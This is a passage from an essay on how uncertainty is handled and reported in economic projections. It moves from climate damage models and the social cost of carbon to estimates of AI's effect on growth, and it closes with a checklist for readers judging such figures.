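A common remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model thousands of times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain parameters. Suppose the modeller who uses the square is unsure about the 2% and draws the loss at 3°C from between 1% and 3%. The simulated losses at 6°C then range from 3.9% to 11%. The other modeller's 14% lies outside that range, although both started with the same central estimate. More runs would not help, because every run uses the square.

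Such simulations show a model's builder which parameters matter most, so Pindyck goes slightly too far in concluding that we learn nothing from them. But he is right that the resulting range describes the model and may have little to do with the world.

His remaining objection is about catastrophe, which he and Weitzman both consider the main reason to cut emissions sharply. Modellers choose parameters that give a loss of a few per cent for warming of 1°C to 4°C, so he considers it meaningless to put 7°C into the same equation.

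Pindyck would replace the models with expert opinion and simple arithmetic. In his example, experts agree that without emission cuts there is a 20% chance of a 10% fall in GDP in 50 years, a 10% chance of a 30% fall and a 5% chance of a 50% fall. The expected loss is 7.5% of GDP, a third of it from the possible 50% fall. At a 3% discount rate, the present value of that year's loss is 1.7% of that year's GDP. At 1% it is 4.6%, and at 5% only 0.7%. Dividing the present value of avoiding such losses by the emission cuts needed to avoid them gives a rough social cost of carbon. The discount rate still changes the result sevenfold, but readers can easily see that it does.

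### What the defenders reply

Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, reply that regulators need a number for the social cost of carbon and that leaving it out means choosing zero. The US road safety agency left it out of a 2006 fuel economy rule because published estimates varied widely. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent the rule back and noted that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a tonne, the average of a $14 estimate and zero. Five months later it recommended $33 for worldwide damage and $2 for damage within the United States.

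A government working group replaced this improvisation with a published procedure. It ran three models on five economic scenarios with 10,000 random draws each, or 150,000 runs for each discount rate. Its 2016 update estimated the average cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $12 with a 5% discount rate, $42 with 3% and $62 with 2.5%. It also reported that 5% of the runs at the 3% rate gave a cost above $123.

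Metcalf and Stock doubt that a panel of experts would do better. Governments usually balance such panels by political outlook, outsiders couldn't reproduce the panel's reasoning, and courts might call a panel arbitrary if its members could not use models. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, adds that much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete science, not from how economists build the models. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) still treats uncertainty, including uncertainty about what people will value in future, as a fundamental challenge for the field.

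Weyant's point means the modellers were not careless, but a range that is too narrow still misleads readers who trust it, whether the gap is in the model or in the science. Metcalf and Stock's argument is much stronger, because a cost-benefit analysis needs a price for carbon. It applies only partly to AI, since no regulation needs a single official figure for how much AI will raise growth. An AI modeller therefore has less justification for giving one.

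### A number that reached bank supervisors

A figure based on real data can also spread widely before others have checked it. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* of how temperature and rainfall affect regional economic growth. They estimated that climate change would lower world income by 19% within 26 years, costing $38 trillion a year by 2049. According to Retraction Watch (2025), readers had opened the paper more than 300,000 times before its authors retracted it in December 2025.

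Two critiques had appeared that August. In one, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang noted that the study's loss for 2100, 62% of world GDP, was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. They found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan, which produces about 0.1% of world output. Without that country, the result matched the earlier work.

The other critique, by Christof Schötz, concerned the margin of error, which was too small because the analysis treated regions as independent. Regions within a country share governments, recessions and harvests, so a thousand regions contain much less information than a thousand independent cases would.

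The revised study uses corrected data and a different method. The central estimate moved only from 19% to 17%, but according to the journal's retraction notice the range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the new version still ignores many links between distant regions in the same economic zone.

By then the estimate had entered bank supervision. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, writes climate scenarios that its members can use to test how banks would cope with a warmer world. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, the network had recently updated its scenarios with the Potsdam figures, which were gloomier than its previous ones. A bank that applies such a scenario's GDP path to its loans gets a figure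 for its own losses. That figure could depend partly on faulty Uzbek statistics, which the bank would have no reason to look for.

The Potsdam authors maintain that their main conclusion stands. Their institute, PIK, reports in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that damages up to mid-century are still substantial and exceed the cost of cutting emissions. The EDHEC Climate Institute supports them, having found losses of the same order of magnitude from different data. A critique published by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, argues that the study exaggerated the damage by adding up the effects of past weather without letting them fade. Banks gain if supervisors assume smaller losses, but the objection could still be right.

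Repairing the data and the method moved the central estimate of the loss for 2049 by only two points, which is some reassurance. But dropping Uzbekistan cut the loss for 2100 to about a third of its original size. The dates differ, so these results don't strictly conflict, but the size of the estimated damage clearly depends on how one handles the bad data. Repeating the estimate with each country left out in turn, and reporting the largest change, would have exposed the problem before publication. Andrews and Farboodi ran a similar check when they dropped individual release dates from their study of bond yields.

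### From 0.07 to 30 points a year

Cunningham lists published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, and the largest is more than 400 times the smallest. They come from academics, banks and international bodies, including the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. A selection:

| Estimate | Points a year, as listed | What the figure measures |
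|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US total factor productivity over ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP up to 2035 |
| International Monetary Fund | 0.2 | European productivity over five years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | Productivity over the next decade |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US labour productivity in the ten years after widespread adoption |
| BIS | 2.5 | GDP over ten years |
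| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total growth if AI does all work within 20 years |
| *GATE* | 30 | Total growth of world output with default settings |

Over ten years, the first growth rate would raise output by 0.7%, and the last would multiply it by nearly 14. But the list overstates how much economists disagree, because the studies mostly address different questions. Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI similar to today's where it is profitable to use. Korinek and Suh calculated what would follow if AI could do everything. Their 18% and GATE's 30% also include the two or three percentage points of growth that would happen anyway.

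The list also makes some estimates look more independent than they are. The BIS economists calculated AI's effect on GDP by assuming that it would add 1.5 points to productivity growth. They based that assumption partly on Goldman Sachs's estimate, so citing both counts the 1.5 points twice.

An entry in the list also doesn't mean that its author believes it. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, says he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next decade. He expects such growth later, and he allows that the model may be wrong. GATE's interactive website conveys this well, but a figure copied into a table loses that context.

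### Asking the experts

The closest thing to Pindyck's panel of experts for AI is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

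They forecast the US economy in general and then under three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave that a 14% chance on average. The median forecasts of yearly GDP growth in 2045–49 were:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
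| 80% range if progress is rapid | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% |

If AI progresses rapidly, economists also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute roughly half of the fall to AI. They expect much less growth than in GATE or the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, citing the decades it took electricity and computers to raise productivity, an ageing population, and shortages of power and chips.

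Karger and colleagues find that forecasters' disagreement about long-run outcomes is mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. If Karger and colleagues are right, even with better forecasts of AI capabilities, forecasters would still disagree about long-run growth, because they disagree about how fast firms will adopt AI and how much the remaining bottlenecks matter. Modellers build assumptions about both into their equations.

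The answers are a useful record of what these people believe but weaker evidence about the future. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 121 were in the final sample. It reweighted the economists by experience and region, but that can't correct for any difference in outlook between those who agreed to take part and those who didn't. The survey also closed in February 2026, so the answers don't reflect later developments in AI.

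Ranges also need careful interpretation. The economists' 1.0–7.0% range runs from the median of their individual low forecasts to the median of their high forecasts, so it reflects a typical economist's uncertainty. Pooling all the forecasts instead, which adds the disagreement between economists, raised the top of the range to 8.4%. Both ranges leave out the most extreme fifth of outcomes, which Pindyck would examine first.

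### How 3.8 points became "nearly four times larger"

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, AI agents can replace people in production and research and can copy themselves. Across 1,000 runs of the model with randomly drawn parameters, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year on average and Tool World by 2.0%.

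An economy growing by 5.8% a year for 20 years ends up 2.1 times as large as one growing by 2%. Sytsma is therefore wrong to write on RAND's website that this difference of 3.8 points "compounds to make the Agent World economy nearly four times larger by 2045". To end up 3.55 times as large, the average ratio in the results, the Agent World economy would have to grow by 8.7% a year.

This is because Sytsma averaged the growth rates across runs and separately averaged the final sizes. Ten made-up runs produce almost the same effect. In all ten, Tool World grows by 2% a year. Agent World grows by 4.4% in nine of them and by 18.4% in the tenth, so its average growth is 5.8%. After 20 years, it is 1.6 times as large as Tool World in each of the nine runs and almost 20 times as large in the tenth. These ratios average 3.4, and more than half of that comes from the tenth run.

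Sytsma also reports the median advantage, 2.6 points a year, which implies that Agent World ends up about two thirds larger in a typical run. The median is the better guide to how much larger the economy would probably be. The average is useful for tasks such as estimating expected tax revenue, but anyone using it needs to discuss the few explosive runs separately because they contribute so much to the average.

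The same simulations also give a much smaller estimate of Agent World's advantage. Sytsma calculates that, with η at 1, Tool World would need 21% more output over the whole period to be as good as Agent World, after discounting at 8% and allowing for risk aversion. Most of Agent World's advantage arrives in the last few years, so it looks far larger when comparing the economies' final sizes than when comparing them over the full two decades.

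Random sampling cannot fix the problem Pindyck described either. Sytsma grades every parameter by the evidence for it. The parameter that affects the results most, the number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can support, is in the "highly speculative" group, with no direct evidence. Its range is 0.00001 to 0.01. If a modeller draws evenly from that range, about 90% of the draws exceed 0.001. If the modeller instead treats each tenfold step as equally likely, only a third do. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance, but they would give quite different averages.

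All 1,000 runs also assume that AI agents in Agent World can substitute perfectly for human workers. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if people and AI were complements. The report describes the runs both as an upper bound on the economic gains and as a "comprehensive assessment of plausible economic futures", but because of this assumption only the first description is close to accurate.

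False precision is more worrying when it informs policy. Sytsma estimates that having agents able to copy themselves a year earlier is worth 60% of GDP, or 5% for each month. A very cautious planner would accept Tool World if its safety benefits were worth 1.2 years of GDP. Dividing the second figure by the first, the report suggests that safety measures stop being worthwhile if they cause a delay of about 24 months. But the 60% is a median, and the middle 90% of runs range from 20% to 380%, so the same division gives anything from four months to six years.

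### Ways to report a result

Many modellers now publish scenarios without probabilities, as the Anthropic Institute did. This suits a subject where nobody can defend a probability, but readers tend to supply their own, and with three scenarios they easily mistake the middle one for a forecast. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner avoid having a middle scenario by using four in their study of AI and government budgets. They also look for policies that would work in all four, so nobody has to decide which scenario is most likely.

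A range across several models is more informative if the models differ substantially. The US working group on carbon gave its three models equal weight, although one, FUND, consistently produced lower damages than the others. Metcalf and Stock point out that equal weights imply equal credibility. Reporting each model separately would have avoided that judgement and shown readers how much the estimate depends on the choice of model.

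Attaching probabilities to results makes sense when the modeller has measured the parameters. Otherwise, a set of runs is better presented as a test of the model. For instance, Lennox and Dixon's alternative simulations of Australia would justify reporting a headline GDP gain of "about 30%, but possibly 20% or 45%".

Where possible, the most useful reports give the conditions under which a conclusion changes. Under Hulten's theorem, AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth for ten years if the share of GDP it affects, multiplied by the cost saving, is about 10%. With Acemoglu's saving of 14%, AI would have to affect tasks that make up about 70% of GDP, compared with the 4.6% he expects. With a saving of 30%, a third of GDP would be enough. Readers can compare these rough thresholds with new adoption surveys even if they disagree with the modeller about what is likely.

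This works well when one or two inputs dominate. With ten uncertain inputs there are too many combinations to print, but an interactive version like GATE's lets readers search for the tipping conditions themselves. It also lets them adjust the inputs until they get the answer they want, which is Pindyck's complaint. The modeller should therefore still publish the few conditions that matter most.

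### A checklist for reading a projection

- Check the unit, and whether the number is extra growth or all growth.
- Compound the growth rate with a calculator. If the result doesn't match the headline, look for an average over lopsided runs and use the median.
- Look for what every run has in common, such as fixed employment or AI that substitutes perfectly for people. The reported range excludes any world where that assumption is false.
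- Find the input that moves the result most and read the evidence for it. If there is none, treat the result as an illustration.
- Trace shared inputs before counting two projections as agreement.
- Ask whether the result survives without any one country, year or experiment.
- Work out what would reverse the conclusion, and whether anyone has ruled it out.
- Look for a date by which published figures could prove the projection wrong.
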